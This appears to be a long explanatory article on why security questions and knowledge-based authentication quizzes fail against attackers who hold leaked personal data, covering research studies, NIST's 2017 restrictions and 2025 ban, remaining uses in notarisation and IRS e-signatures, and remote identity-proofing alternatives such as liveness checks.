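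| Kind of knowledge | Recorded? | Inferable? | Replaceable? | Revealed by use? | Remembered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random memorised secret | No | No | Yes | Yes | Only with practice |
| Implicitly learned skill | No | No | Yes, by retraining | Yes, to someone who records the session | By about half of users after a week |
| Unrecorded shared experience | No, if nobody present kept a record | Sometimes | Only by choosing another memory | Yes | Often |
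| False answer | Sometimes, in stolen lists | Often | Yes | Yes | Poorly |
| Recent activity | Yes | Yes | Changes by itself | Only that day's answer | About half to three-quarters of the time |
| Transaction history | Yes | Partly | Changes by itself | Only that answer | Poorly |
| Preference | Often | Often | Hardly | Yes | Less each year |
| Biographical fact | Yes | Often | No | Yes | Fairly well |

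### Facts, preferences and purchases

*Using Episodic Memory for User Authentication* (Woo, Artstein and colleagues, 2019) proposes "life-experience passwords", which consist of several facts about one event the user chooses, such as a trip or a wedding. *Changing users' security behaviour towards security questions* (Micallef, 2017) notes that these are harder to guess than ordinary security questions, but that recall was only about 50% after six months. For a wedding, an attacker with the full record would also have the photographs, the guest list and the hotel booking.

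Preferences are no safer, since people post about them and their purchases reveal them. Word associations leave fewer traces, because hardly anyone writes down that "river" makes them think of "ladder". In the study of 86 New Zealand undergraduates mentioned earlier, someone close to the student guessed 7% of the word associations, compared with 39.5% of the personal answers (Senarath, Arachchilage and Gupta, 2017, *Security Strength Indicator in Fallback Authentication*). But the students recalled only 39% of their own associations, about half their rate for personal answers.

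Some call centres ask about recent transactions. A leaked answer soon goes out of date, but emailed receipts and bank alerts contain the current answers, and customers take little notice of what they bought. In *My Mother's Maiden Name Is Not a Security Control* (Malik, 2026), a security writer describes a call on which he could name only one of his last three transactions, while a thief reading his email might have named more.

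A language model can make questions of this kind more forgiving of differences in wording. *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* describes a system in which a model writes questions from the verifier's documents about the user, such as recent account activity, and judges the answers by their meaning. The system accepted 99.5% of valid answers whose wording differed from the stored version, and only 0.1% of wrong ones. This could spare many honest users a false rejection, but it does not stop an attacker who has read the same account activity and can therefore answer correctly.

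### Questions about the last few days

Autobiographical authentication asks users about recent events and checks their answers against their phone's logs. In *Exploring Capturable Everyday Memory for Autobiographical Authentication*, Das, Hayashi and Hong (2013) liked the idea because users don't have to register anything and an overheard answer is soon useless. They also expected such memories to be hard for others to discover because the memories fade within days or weeks.

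Their app asked 24 people who had called them at a certain time, where they had been, which app they had used, and so on. Over two weeks the participants gave 2,167 answers and got about 64% right, doing better on places and communications than on apps and websites. With owners making so many mistakes, a strict pass mark would have locked most of them out. Das and colleagues instead calculated how confident the verifier should be that the claimant was the owner, taking into account the mistakes that owners typically make. The principle is Bayes' rule, under which each answer changes the odds:

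new odds = old odds × P(answer | owner) / P(answer | impostor)

If owners give the right answer 64% of the time and impostors 32%, a right answer doubles the odds that the claimant is the owner. The score therefore depends heavily on what the verifier assumes about impostors. In simulations with five kinds of impostor, the method generally gave owners high scores and impostors low ones.

Tests with real acquaintances gave mixed results. *Geographical Security Questions for Fallback Authentication* (Addas, Thorpe and Salehi-Abari, 2019) describes a study by Hang and colleagues in which recruited adversaries correctly guessed 65% of answers about outgoing text messages. In a field study by AlBayram and colleagues, which asked only about the previous 24 hours, users scored 76% on questions about calls, while the better-informed adversaries scored 13%. On questions about locations, the scores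 were 69% and 28%. Questions about calls therefore separate owners from acquaintances quite well, but the phone company also has the call records, and thieves stole AT&T's in 2024.

### GeoSQ and its 2^94 possible answers

Addas and colleagues built GeoSQ, an Android app that asks ten questions of the form "Where were you on 14 February at 4 p.m.?" It logs places where the user has spent at least five minutes, but leaves out any where they stayed for more than five hours, such as home or work, because other people could guess those. The user answers by putting a marker on a map. An answer is correct if the marker is within 200 metres of the right place, and seven correct answers let the user in.

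The researchers enrolled 19 pairs of people who knew each other, and 18 pairs returned after 7 to 11 days. Each person answered questions about their own movements, then swapped phones and tried to answer the other person's.

On paper, GeoSQ is extremely hard to guess. The researchers assumed that people stay within 12 km of home, an area of about 452 square kilometres. Dividing this into squares with 200-metre sides gives about 11,300 possible places per question, and the number of ways to fill in seven answers with different places is:

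11,307 × 11,306 × … × 11,301 ≈ 2^94

This is somewhat too high, because a marker can be up to 200 metres off in any direction, which covers about three times the area of one square, and an attacker needs to place only seven of the ten correctly. Allowing for both, someone placing markers at random would have about 1 chance in 2^76, which is still too small for random guessing to be practical.

Acquaintances answered 35% of the questions correctly on average, and 5.8% of them passed. A 5.8% chance of passing is equivalent to about 4 bits of security. The 94-bit figure assumes that attackers place markers at random, with every field and stranger's house in the circle equally likely to be the answer. But the participants were all undergraduates recruited at one university, and a friend could guess the cafeteria or the gym.

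The owners did little better than their acquaintances. They got about half of the questions right, took around five minutes, and usually failed. The table shows what would have happened with a lower pass mark.

| Correct answers needed | Owners admitted | Acquaintances admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 11.7% | 5.8% |
| 6 of 10 | 32.8% | 14.7% |
| 5 of 10 | 61% | about 24% |

With 36 people, the top row amounts to about four owners and two acquaintances, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the basic problem is clear. A huge number of possible answers hinders blind guessing but doesn't help owners remember where they were. To let most owners in, the verifier has to lower the pass mark so far that it also admits a quarter of their acquaintances.

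Asking more questions would eventually separate people who get 50% right from people who get 35% right. If the answers were independent, keeping both false acceptance and false rejection to 5% would take about 115 questions. At the study's pace, answering them would take nearly an hour, after three or four months of logging. Albayram and Khan, in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Using Hints for Autobiographical Authentication*, studied giving users hints to improve their recall, but a hint can also help an acquaintance.

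Neither change would stop an attacker with the full record. GeoSQ's participants were free to look things up, and some checked their Google location history or their transit app. A thief with access to the same accounts could check them for every question. *Supporting Human Memory by Reconstructing Personal Episodic Narratives from Digital Traces* (2020) describes an experiment in which software searched people's digital records for meals they had eaten out in the previous month. For all but two participants, the software found more of these meals than the participant had recalled.

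If this attacker gets nearly every answer right and the owner gets half of them right, then by Bayes' rule each correct answer roughly halves the odds that the claimant is the owner. A verifier that accepts claimants for answering correctly will therefore admit the attacker more often than the owner.

### False answers

False answers stay out of public records, but Google's data showed that people choose predictable ones.

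People who give false answers also forget them. Bonneau and colleagues found that some answers to the question about a first phone number were the wrong length for a phone number, and that inaccurate answers like these were harder to remember. Malik had followed the standard advice to lie. When the agent asked for the make of his first car, he tried "Potato" and then "Batman", and both were wrong. He then failed three times on his mother's maiden name, and the one-time code went to a phone number he had given up years before. He was still locked out after 64 minutes.

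Senarath and colleagues try to improve on this with a meter that rates answers by their length and mix of characters, along with tips for making them stronger. Their example answer for a favourite sport is "CrickICC15@Aus", which combines cricket, the 2015 World Cup and the Australian team that won it. The meter would rate this answer highly, but an attacker who knows the tip and knows that the user is an Australian cricket fan has far fewer answers to try than the odd characters suggest.

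Micallef proposes that software give each user a fictitious person whose life history supplies the answers. The verifier can then control how hard the answers are to guess, but the user has to learn the history. Micallef would teach it through a picture-puzzle game with regular reminders to play, which is a lot to ask of someone who may never need to recover the account.

### Random secrets

If a machine or a set of dice picks a secret at random, nothing in the user's life affects the choice. An attacker who has read all of the user's mail is no better at guessing the secret than a stranger, unless the user wrote it there. With N equally likely possibilities and k tries, the chance of guessing the secret is k/N.

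Suppose a verifier randomly draws two words from a list of 7,776, the number of possible outcomes of five die rolls. There are about 60 million possible pairs, so an attacker allowed ten tries has about a 1 in 6 million chance of guessing the right one. An attacker who made ten tries on each of a million accounts would have about a 15% chance of opening at least one. Three tries per account at the first-pet question would open about 25,000 of the same accounts.

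The calculation fails if users choose the words themselves, because many would pick pairs like "happy birthday". It also depends on throttling, which does not stop someone who has stolen the verifier's file of hashed secrets. Bonneau and Schechter, in *Towards reliable storage of 56-bit secrets in human memory*, estimated that a single processor could make about 10 million guesses per second against a common hash function. At that rate, it would try all 60 million pairs in six seconds.

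A verifier can slow this down by repeating the hash many times. If this makes each check take about two milliseconds, an honest user won't notice, but the attacker has to do about 16,000 times as much work. Bonneau and Schechter estimated from Bitcoin miners' 2013 earnings that 2^70 hash computations would cost about $1 million. The table applies that price to secrets of different lengths, with the two-millisecond delay.

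| Random words | Possible combinations | Cost of trying them all offline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 million | less than 1 cent |
| 3 | 470 billion | about $7 |
| 4 | 3.7 quadrillion | about $51,000 |
| 5 | 28 quintillion | about $400 million |

Computing has become cheaper since 2013, and on average an attacker finds the secret halfway through the list. Two words are enough for a login page that limits guesses and keeps its password file safe. A secret that encrypts a laptop or a password manager's database needs at least five, because nobody can limit the guesses once an attacker has a copy.

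The weak point is that people have to remember the secret. Bonneau and Schechter tested whether people could learn a much longer one than the two-word example, either 12 random letters or six words from a short list. Participants thought they had joined a study of attention, which required them to log in 90 times within 15 days. After they entered their password each time, the page showed part of a code for them to copy. The delay before the code appeared grew slightly with each login, so people could save time by learning it.

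Most participants knew the whole code after about 36 logins. Four people later admitted pretending not to know part of it so that the page wouldn't give them more to learn. At least three days after the study ended, 88% of follow-up participants could recall the code exactly. Two weeks later, that had fallen to 59%.

This result is good for a password that someone types every day but poor for account recovery, where the user may not need the secret for years. Remembering several secrets is harder still. Addas and colleagues cite studies of GeoPass, in which the password is a place on a map. After a week, 97% of users could still log in with a single GeoPass password, but only about 70% succeeded when they had several to remember. When users made up a story for each password, failures from mixing them up fell to 3.7%.

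### Random answers in a password manager

Many security experts recommend writing the secret down. *Security question*, from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, advises answering with a long random phrase and keeping a copy somewhere safe. Password managers can generate and store these phrases, as 1Password's *Create unique answers to security questions* explains.

A user who does this no longer knows the answer but has a device or file that contains it, so the question now tests for something they have. This makes little difference to a stranger guessing the answer, but it matters a great deal for account recovery. A user who can open the password manager can usually find the account's password there too, and a user who has lost access to it has lost both the password and the answer. Malware that copies the password manager's contents also gets both. A verifier that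 wants users to keep a random string could just as well give them a recovery code.

Random answers are also a problem when a person checks them. Healey (2015), in *Re: gmail security is a joke*, a post to a mailing list for network operators, bet $20 that a caller could satisfy a support agent by describing the answer as about 20 garbled characters. Healey recommended using three or four dictionary words instead.

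A customer's account in *Password Managers and Security Questions* (2015) shows why an agent might be so lenient. The customer used 50-character random strings as answers. When a company's live chat agent asked for the model of their first car, the customer looked up the string and gave it correctly. The agent asked how anyone could remember it, said the answer should be an easy detail, and told the customer to replace it with "a real secure answer".

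A 50-character random string has over 300 bits of entropy, but that doesn't help if the agent accepts a description of the string instead of the string itself. If one agent in 20 would do so, an attacker whose ten calls reach ten different agents has a 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%, chance of getting in. The verifier can prevent this by hiding the stored answer from its agents. The agent types in what the caller says, and the software shows only whether it matches.

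### Skills that people cannot describe

People can learn a skill, such as riding a bicycle, without being able to explain it. In *Neuroscience Meets Cryptography* (2012), Bojinov and colleagues used this to create a password that its owner cannot disclose, even under threat.

The user plays a computer game similar to Guitar Hero, pressing one of six keys as circles fall down six columns. The game keeps repeating a hidden sequence of 30 keys. Every pair of different keys occurs exactly once in the sequence, so no pair stands out, and there are about 2^38 such sequences. After 30 to 45 minutes, most players are better at the hidden sequence than at others, although they can't reproduce it. To log in, they play for another five or six minutes. The game mixes the trained sequence with two unfamiliar ones, and the verifier checks whether they do better on the trained one.

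Just after training, players hit 79.2% of the keys in the trained sequence and 70.6% in the others. The difference is clear for a group but less reliable for individuals. The test detected the training in 25 of 35 people. In a second experiment, it did so in 15 of 32 people after a week. A test twice as long detected it in 49 of 80 people after two weeks.

The researchers' statistical cut-off would also let an untrained player pass by luck about once in 40 attempts. As with GeoSQ, the number of possible secrets is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to get in. An impostor could instead play badly on purpose during two of the three sequences, with a one-in-three chance of choosing the right one to play well. Bojinov and colleagues suggest training people on four sequences and mixing them with eight unfamiliar ones, which would cut the chance of picking the right four to 1 in 495.

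Extracting the secret from a trained player was difficult. When 34 players were tested on all 150 possible three-key fragments, they did no better on the fragments from their own sequence than on the rest. Players did show some learning on longer fragments, but there are far more of those to test. Someone who records several successful logins can work out the sequence, and the user then has to train on a new one.

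The scheme only makes sense where a guard can watch the user play. *Chill-Pass* (2016) points out that an attacker who cannot extract the secret may still be able to force the victim to perform the task, and over the internet the verifier would not see this. *Towards Implicit Visual Memory-Based Authentication* (Castelluccia, Dürmuth and colleagues, 2017) applied implicit memory to images to spare users the effort of remembering a password. But few customers would train for half an hour for a webmail account, and a test that fails to recognize many legitimate users does not help people who are already locked out.

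### Memories that nobody recorded

Language models have made records much easier to search, but an attacker with the full record still cannot find a conversation or event that the people involved never photographed, wrote about or mentioned in a message. Relying on memories of this kind is sound in principle, but nobody can be sure which memories left no record.

Only one of the people present needs to have made a recording. If each of four people on a camping trip has an independent 10% chance of recording a particular conversation, the chance that at least one of them records it is 1 − 0.9^4, or 34%. That chance will rise as more people use devices that record by default. *REMORA* (2026) describes a voice assistant intended to help people live independently. It captures conversations and answers questions about them later. In pilot sessions, participants asked it what someone had said,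 who a person was, and where they had put an object. People might choose details like these for a shared-memory challenge because they seem too trivial for anyone to have written down.

Older memories are safer, since few people carried a recorder in 1995. But if a family talks about a 1995 holiday near an assistant that records conversations, the assistant creates a record of it 30 years later. Using a memory to verify someone's identity over the phone can also create a record if either person's phone transcribes the call.

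An attacker may also be able to guess what happened. In the earlier father and daughter example, an impostor who had seen photographs of a dog and a barbecue might have guessed that the dog ate the sausages. A more unusual event would be harder to guess, but it would work as a question only if both people remember it the same way.

These problems weaken the protection but don't remove it, and a father who can ask follow-up questions may still catch an impostor. A bank cannot use such memories, because storing the answer would put the memory on record.

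## Where personal questions are now banned and where they remain

US government agencies once relied on questions drawn from credit files, but NIST restricted these questions in 2017 and banned them from identity verification in 2025. Some state laws still call for them, and so does the IRS when taxpayers sign certain forms online.

### What NIST restricted in 2017

NIST's catalogue entry for *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Grassi, Fenton and colleagues, 2017) is dated 22 June 2017, about five weeks before Equifax discovered its breach, so the breach cannot have prompted the guidance. NIST corrected the document that December, after the breach was public, but its list of changes does not include the section on personal questions.

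NIST's other reasons, according to GAO, were that attackers could easily discover many of the answers, the questions had few possible responses, and people's memory lapses made the method frustrating and prone to error.

NIST's 2017 guidance restricted personal questions but did not ban them outright. It divided identity proofing into three steps: working out which person the applicant claims to be, checking that their documents or other evidence are genuine, and checking that the evidence belongs to the applicant. Verifiers could use personal questions freely in the first step, but NIST limited their use in the last, which it calls verification.

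NIST restricted personal questions more tightly when the verifier needed to be more certain of the applicant's identity. At the lowest of its three assurance levels, the verifier did not have to link the applicant to a real person. The middle level required "strong" verification, but questions could earn only a "fair" rating, so they could link the applicant to one piece of evidence but not complete the check alone. NIST banned the questions at the highest level, which required the applicant to appear in person or under live supervision.

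Where questions were still allowed, Grassi and colleagues set conditions that most credit-file questions would fail. The verifier could use only information that nobody except the applicant and the official source should know, and nothing that was available free, for sale or on the black market. This condition also covered the details an applicant enters to start the quiz, so a verifier could hardly begin with a Social Security number and date of birth. NIST also prohibited questions whose answers never change, such as the make of a first car.

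NIST preferred questions about a recent transaction between the verifier and the applicant. For example, the verifier could pay two small sums into the applicant's bank account and ask for the amounts and transaction numbers. NIST required at least 20 bits of entropy, which is equivalent to 1,048,576 equally likely possibilities. It said seven digits were enough, while six digits give only 1,000,000 possibilities.

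An ordinary quiz could be much weaker than a transaction check. NIST required at least four questions, all answered correctly, and any multiple-choice question needed at least four options. The weakest permitted quiz had 4^4, or 256, possible sets of answers, which is only 8 bits. A blind guess was about 4,000 times more likely to pass it than to pass the weakest permitted transaction check.

### The agencies that kept asking

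The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, requires agencies to adopt NIST's technical guidance within a year, which in this case meant by June 2018. In May 2019, GAO reported that four of the six agencies it examined, all with large public websites, still used credit-file questions.

Two agencies had stopped using personal questions: the IRS, for Get Transcript, and the General Services Administration, for Login.gov, a shared sign-in service for government websites. The Social Security Administration and the Postal Service intended to reduce or end their use but had no complete plans. The Department of Veterans Affairs had added other checks for some applicants, but it also relied on a Defense Department login service that used the questions. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the insurance website Healthcare.gov, had no plans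 to stop using them.

The four agencies had added precautions, but these did not solve the problem. CMS made applicants confirm an email address, but an impostor could use their own, as with Get Transcript. The Postal Service wrote to the physical address linked to each identity check, so a victim might learn about an impostor only afterwards. Social Security limited the time and number of tries to stop fraudsters from researching the answers, which does little against someone who researched them beforehand. It also sent a code by email or text message, but NIST officials told GAO that such codes did not make up for the weak questions.

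CMS had the most serious objection. Its parent department, Health and Human Services, argued that banning the questions without a workable alternative was not feasible. The department said no other method would suit all the people CMS serves, including those in rural areas far from an office and those without mobile phones. CMS officials also cited a user study in which people preferred the questions to any available alternative.

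GAO accepted that no single method would reach everyone, but argued that CMS could combine several. CMS already asked people who failed the quiz to post their information for manual review, so it had one method that required no phone or travel. Posting documents is slow and staff time costs money, but NIST's guidance did not allow agencies to keep the questions to save money. People's preference for the quiz is weak evidence that it is safe, since most applicants never find out whether an impostor could have passed it.

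GAO agreed that agencies needed more help. NIST had described acceptable evidence but had not explained how to check it remotely or what to do for people without the right technology. GAO therefore made recommendations to NIST and OMB as well as to the four agencies. It now lists all six recommendations as implemented, but the table shows that this does not always mean an agency has stopped asking personal questions.

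| Agency | What GAO recommended | Why GAO closed the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| CMS | A plan to stop using questions | Its department supplied a plan in October 2023 |
| Social Security Administration | A plan to stop | It developed a plan with milestones |
| Veterans Affairs | A plan to stop | It developed a plan with milestones |
| Postal Service | A plan to stop | It introduced a check without personal questions for Informed Delivery, its mail-preview service |
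| NIST | More guidance on alternatives | It issued further guidance and resources |
| OMB | A requirement for agencies to report progress | Its updated policy required annual reports |

Only the Postal Service's entry describes a working replacement. GAO had asked CMS, Social Security and Veterans Affairs for plans, and it closed those recommendations when it received the plans. CMS's plan came more than five years after the original deadline, although its parent department had by then dropped its objection. NIST's further material included *SP 800-63-3 Implementation Resources* (2020), which covers how to collect evidence digitally and which security features to look for in documents.

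### The 2025 ban and its limits

NIST replaced the 2017 rules in July 2025. The new *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) drops the detailed conditions for quizzes and states that knowledge-based methods "SHALL NOT be used for identity verification". The ban applies at all three assurance levels. It matters more at the lowest level than it would have in 2017, because that level now requires some evidence that applicants are who they claim to be.

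The one use still permitted for personal questions is in fraud management, the extra checks an identity-proofing service runs to spot suspicious applications. For example, if an applicant's driving licence passes inspection but he cannot name any street he has lived on, the service may look more closely at his application. Even if he names every street correctly, the service must still verify by another method that the licence is his.

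NIST requires a service to assess the privacy risks before it introduces a fraud check, monitor how well the check works, and give people a way to resolve a failure. If the check is automated and remote, NIST also recommends that the service offer a review by a trained member of staff to applicants who fail. A quiz that silently rejects everyone who forgets the name of an old lender would not meet these requirements.

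The rules apply to federal agencies, but they cover national security systems only with separate approval. An agency that buys identity proofing therefore needs a company that follows them. Other organisations may adopt the rules voluntarily. Banks, phone companies and private call centres can still ask personal questions unless their own regulators forbid it, and the ban has no force in Britain or the European Union. The agent in the failed support call described earlier was still using personal questions.

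The document also covers only identity proofing. NIST covers login and account recovery in a companion volume, so this sentence does not ban every security question.

### Remote notarisation

A notary confirms who is signing a document such as a property deed. In remote notarisation, the signer appears by video, and many US states have required a quiz based on the signer's credit file as part of the identity check. These are state rules, so NIST's ban does not override them.

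Florida Statutes' *Standards for electronic and online notarization; rulemaking authority* (2022) sets minimum standards that apply until the state adopts rules at least as protective. The signer must answer at least 80% of the questions correctly and may retry once. Washington Administrative Code's *WAC 308-30-300* describes a quiz with the same time limit and the same number of questions, options and correct answers. The table compares Florida's minimum with the weakest multiple-choice quiz that NIST allowed in 2017. The last three rows are calculated from the rules, assuming independent attempts.

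| | NIST, 2017 | Florida |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 4 | 5 |
| Options per question | 4 | 5 |
| Correct answers needed | 4 | 4 |
| Time limit | 2 minutes of inactivity per question | 2 minutes for the whole quiz |
| Attempts | 3 | 2 |
| Chance of passing by blind guessing, one attempt | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Chance by blind guessing, all attempts | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Chance if the attacker knows two answers each time, all attempts | 18% | 20% |

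Florida's quiz has more questions and more options, but it lets the signer miss one, which cancels out the benefit. An attacker who knows three of the five answers on each attempt has a 59% chance of passing within two attempts, and one who knows four is certain to pass. Although NIST had advised against reusing questions, the second quiz may repeat up to three from the first, which could help an attacker who has looked up the answers between attempts.

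The two-minute limit makes it harder to look up answers during the quiz, but an attacker can run a profiling agent before the session starts.

Besides the quiz, Florida requires software to inspect the signer's identity document, and the notary sees the signer on video. But the document check and the quiz are not independent if one leaked file supplies both the details for a forged licence and the past addresses needed to pass the quiz.

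States differ on whether the quiz is compulsory. A 2024 version of a rule in the Illinois Administrative Code requires identity proofing to be performed with such a quiz. Florida's law, as reproduced by FindLaw, also accepts another method of identity proofing that meets the state's standards, and waives these checks if the notary personally knows the signer.

Some states are adding alternatives without removing the questions. Michigan Notary Association's *Michigan Advances Secure Remote Notarization with the Approval of Biometric Identity Verification* (2026) reports that Michigan's standards of March 2026 allow biometric checks, which compare physical features such as a face, alongside knowledge-based authentication. Honest signers get a choice, but so does an impostor who has bought a victim's credit file and can choose to answer the questions. Proof (2025), a company that provides remote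 notarisation, still named the questions as one of the two main ways to link a signer to an identity.

### Electronic tax signatures

The most surprising place where personal questions remain is the IRS, where they failed to stop the Get Transcript fraud. When a tax preparer files a client's return electronically, the client often signs Form 8879, which authorises the preparer to enter the client's PIN. Form 8878 does the same for some requests for more time to file. If the client signs either form electronically and remotely, the preparer's software must check their identity with a quiz of personal questions.

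The IRS says in its FAQ that the personal questions are usually multiple-choice and ask about things such as a mortgage lender, a financed car or a former address. Clients must pass each time they sign remotely. When they sign in person, the preparer inspects a photo ID instead, but may skip this for a client of several years whose identity the preparer has already verified.

The requirement is in IRS Publication 1345, the agency's handbook for authorised electronic filers. The IRS's *QuickAlerts* (2026) announced a new edition on 8 January 2026. *Is Knowledge-Based Authentication Enough for Remote Signing?*, an article by the electronic-signature company Verdocs, quotes the December 2025 revision as still requiring the questions.

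The handbook bases the check on NIST standards, calling for "Level 2" assurance under Special Publication 800-63. It uses the publication's pre-2017 title, "Electronic Authentication Guideline". NIST has since changed the title and the levels, and the current version bans using questions for verification. Whether the ban applies to this procedure is debatable, because the preparer is a private business but a federal agency requires the check.

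The IRS treats tax preparers differently from their clients. According to its *IRM Procedural Update* (2025), new users of its online services for tax professionals must create a profile with ID.me, a commercial identity-checking company. GAO reported in 2019 that ID.me could inspect identity documents and compare their photographs with a picture of the applicant, although it also used personal questions at that time.

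The quiz also protects only one way of signing. After three failed attempts, the preparer must obtain a handwritten signature, and IRS rules let clients return the signed form by post, fax, email or a website. An impostor who fails the quiz could sign by hand and email a scan. Three failures might make the preparer suspicious, but an impostor who expected to fail could sign by hand from the start.

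### The case for keeping the questions

Personal questions are cheap, and applicants can answer them in a couple of minutes without a smartphone, a trip to an office, or a photo of their face. The alternatives all have drawbacks. GAO noted that in-person checks require staff and offices, mailed codes take time to arrive, and criminals can redirect text messages meant for someone else's phone. An agency that removed the questions without replacing them could shut out people who are entitled to benefits.

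The quiz also excludes some people. TaxDome's *How to e-sign with KBA (Form 8879)*, a help page for tax software, states that the check works only with a Social Security number, not with an Individual Taxpayer Identification Number, which the IRS gives to some people for tax purposes. PropLogix, a property-services company, warns that people with less than three to five years of credit history, such as minors and foreign nationals, are unlikely to pass the notarisation quiz. Keeping the questions as the only remote option therefore helps people without phones but disadvantages people without credit files. One alternative, a code sent to a confirmed postal address, requires neither a phone nor a credit file.

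A more modest defence is that a quiz can be useful as one weak signal among several, even if nobody should rely on it alone. This is close to NIST's current position and can be tested with a calculation.

Suppose a verifier receives 10,000 applications, 100 of them from impostors, and 80% of real applicants pass the quiz. Impostors who hold the victim's data pass 82% of the time, as the thieves did in the Get Transcript fraud. Impostors without it pass 1.3% of the time by guessing. The table shows what the verifier can infer from the result if 60 of the impostors hold the data, and if all of them do.

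| | 60 impostors hold the data | All 100 hold the data |
|---|---|---|
| Impostors who pass | 50 | 82 |
| Impostors who fail | 50 | 18 |
| Real applicants who fail | 1,980 | 1,980 |
| Share of impostors among those who pass | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Share of impostors among those who fail | 2.5% | 0.9% |

In the first case, the quiz is a weak signal. Someone who fails is about four times as likely to be an impostor as someone who passes, but more than 97% of those who fail are still genuine. In the second case, someone who fails is very slightly less likely to be an impostor, because impostors who have the file do better than real people relying on memory. As data and research get cheaper, verifiers move from the first case towards the second.

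The result depends on the assumed 80% pass rate for real applicants. If 95% of them passed, failure would still be a sign of fraud even if every impostor had the data, and impostors would make up 3.5% of those who failed. A verifier that wants to keep the questions as a signal should regularly compare the pass rates of applicants it later finds to be genuine and those it finds to be impostors, because a new breach may let impostors pass a quiz they used to fail.

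## Proving identity for the first time without personal questions

A verifier that stops using personal questions still has to check that applicants are who they claim to be. NIST's 2025 rules, by Temoshok and colleagues, base this check on evidence, meaning a document or account that an organisation issued after checking the holder's identity. Applicants must do more than show that they know what is printed on it.

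### Resolve, validate, link

Suppose a woman applies online for a government benefit and offers her driving licence as evidence. The service takes the same three steps as under the 2017 rules:

1. Resolution: it collects her name, date of birth, address and licence number to work out which person she claims to be.
2. Validation: it checks that nobody has forged or altered the licence, and compares the details with a reliable source, such as the motor vehicle department that issued it.
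3. Verification: it checks that she is the person to whom the department issued the licence.

An attacker with the full record can pass the first step and the part of the second that compares details, because both rely only on facts. The licence scans leaked from IDScan show everything printed on the front of a licence. Security therefore depends on detecting forgeries and, finally, on linking the licence to the applicant.

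NIST grades identity evidence by how carefully the issuer checked the holder and how hard the evidence is to fake. A bank or phone account can count as "fair". A driving licence can count as "strong", because it carries a portrait and comes from a publicly accountable issuer. "Superior" evidence, such as a passport with a chip, also carries the issuer's digital signature. At the middle assurance level, an applicant needs one superior piece, two strong pieces, or one strong and one fair.

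### Ways to link evidence to a person

The table lists the methods NIST accepts for the last step. The final column shows which evidence each method can link to the applicant at the middle level.

| Method | What it proves | How it fails | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code posted to a validated address | The applicant can open mail sent there | A relative opens the letter, or a thief has the mail forwarded | Any that gives the address |
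| Code sent to a validated phone number | The applicant can receive calls or texts on it | A thief moves the number to another phone | Fair |
| Login to an existing account | The applicant controls an account whose owner another organisation has identified | An attacker has taken over the account | Fair or strong |
| Micro-deposit, a tiny payment whose amount the applicant reports | The applicant can see a bank account's transactions | An attacker can see the account or its email alerts | Fair |
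| Facial comparison by a trained person, live or from a recording | The applicant looks like the portrait | The applicant is a look-alike, the portrait is forged or, remotely, the face is synthetic | Any with a portrait |
| Automated biometric comparison | The applicant's face or fingerprint matches the one on file | As above | Any with a biometric record |

The Get Transcript fraud showed that a code is useful only if the service gets the address from a source other than the applicant. NIST no longer lets emailed codes link evidence to a person. For a driving licence at the middle level, the service must confirm the address on the licence with an authoritative source, then send the code there by post.

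Codes sent by post need at least six random digits and expire after 21 days when sent within the contiguous United States. Someone with three guesses at a six-digit code has a 3 in a million chance of getting it right, however much they know about the applicant. Intercepting letters one household at a time is slow, which NIST considers a reasonable deterrent to attacks on many people at once. However, a spouse or lodger can easily intercept a letter sent to their own home.

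A service that accepts another organisation's login as proof of identity relies on that organisation's security. NIST requires the account to have at least two-factor protection or the equivalent, but a bank might still let customers back into a locked account if they can name their first pet. An attacker who knew the pet's name could then use the bank login to impersonate the customer to a government agency. A service that accepts outside logins should therefore ask how users regain access to them.

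### What remote checks catch

Many remote services photograph the applicant's document and compare its portrait with a selfie. They also run a liveness check, which looks for signs that the camera is filming a living person rather than a photograph, mask or screen. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested commercial products for each part in 2025. The table shows the median results reported in Biometric Update's *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing*.

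| Part of the check | Success for genuine users | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Matching selfie to document | 99% | 99.99% of impostors |
| Validating the document | 79% | 87% of fraudulent documents |
| Liveness | 96% | 53% for the most successful spoof |

Multiplying the success rates gives 75%, which fits DHS's finding that about one in four genuine users could not complete the whole process.

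An attacker can avoid the strongest part of the check, the one with the 99.99% figure in the table, by forging a licence with the victim's details and his own photograph. His selfie matches the licence and he is alive, so he passes those two parts as a genuine user would. With the median products, his chance of getting through is about 13% × 99% × 96%, or 12%. That is a large improvement on the quiz, which the Get Transcript thieves passed 82% of the time, and every attempt now needs a forged document. A verifier can close this gap by comparing the selfie with the portrait in the issuer's own records, which NIST allows.

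Document checkers vary widely in accuracy. Biometric Update's *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* reports that one of the seven products tested accepted only 0.88% of fraudulent documents and rejected 3.15% of genuine ones. The other six accepted between 5.68% and 76.68% of fraudulent documents in their worst conditions. NIST's limit is 10% for each kind of error, and only that first product met both limits in this test.

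Liveness results varied just as much. The best of the 12 products that require no action from the user missed 1.7% of spoofs and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. Several others missed at least 80% of attacks in their worst conditions. DHS publishes these results without company names, so a buyer should ask a vendor whether it took part and which entry was its own.

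Face matching is less reliable at telling relatives apart than random strangers. The median product wrongly matched people of similar demographic background about 11 times as often as random pairs, and only seven of 16 products kept that error rate within DHS's limit.

### Synthetic faces and injected video

Liveness checks were designed to detect fakes held up to a camera. In an injection attack, the attacker feeds a recorded or synthetic video into the data stream in place of the camera's image. Face-swapping software can generate this video live, replacing the attacker's face with the victim's while keeping the attacker's movements. One public photograph of the victim may be enough, so people can't protect themselves by trying to keep their faces secret.

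NIST warns that every kind of remote proofing, including video interviews, is vulnerable in some way. It requires services to look for signs that the video does not come from a real camera, examine it for manipulation, and test their detection software on known fakes. It also recommends confirming that the applicant's device is genuine. In a video interview, the agent must ask the applicant to do unpredictable things, such as moving or passing an object in front of their face.

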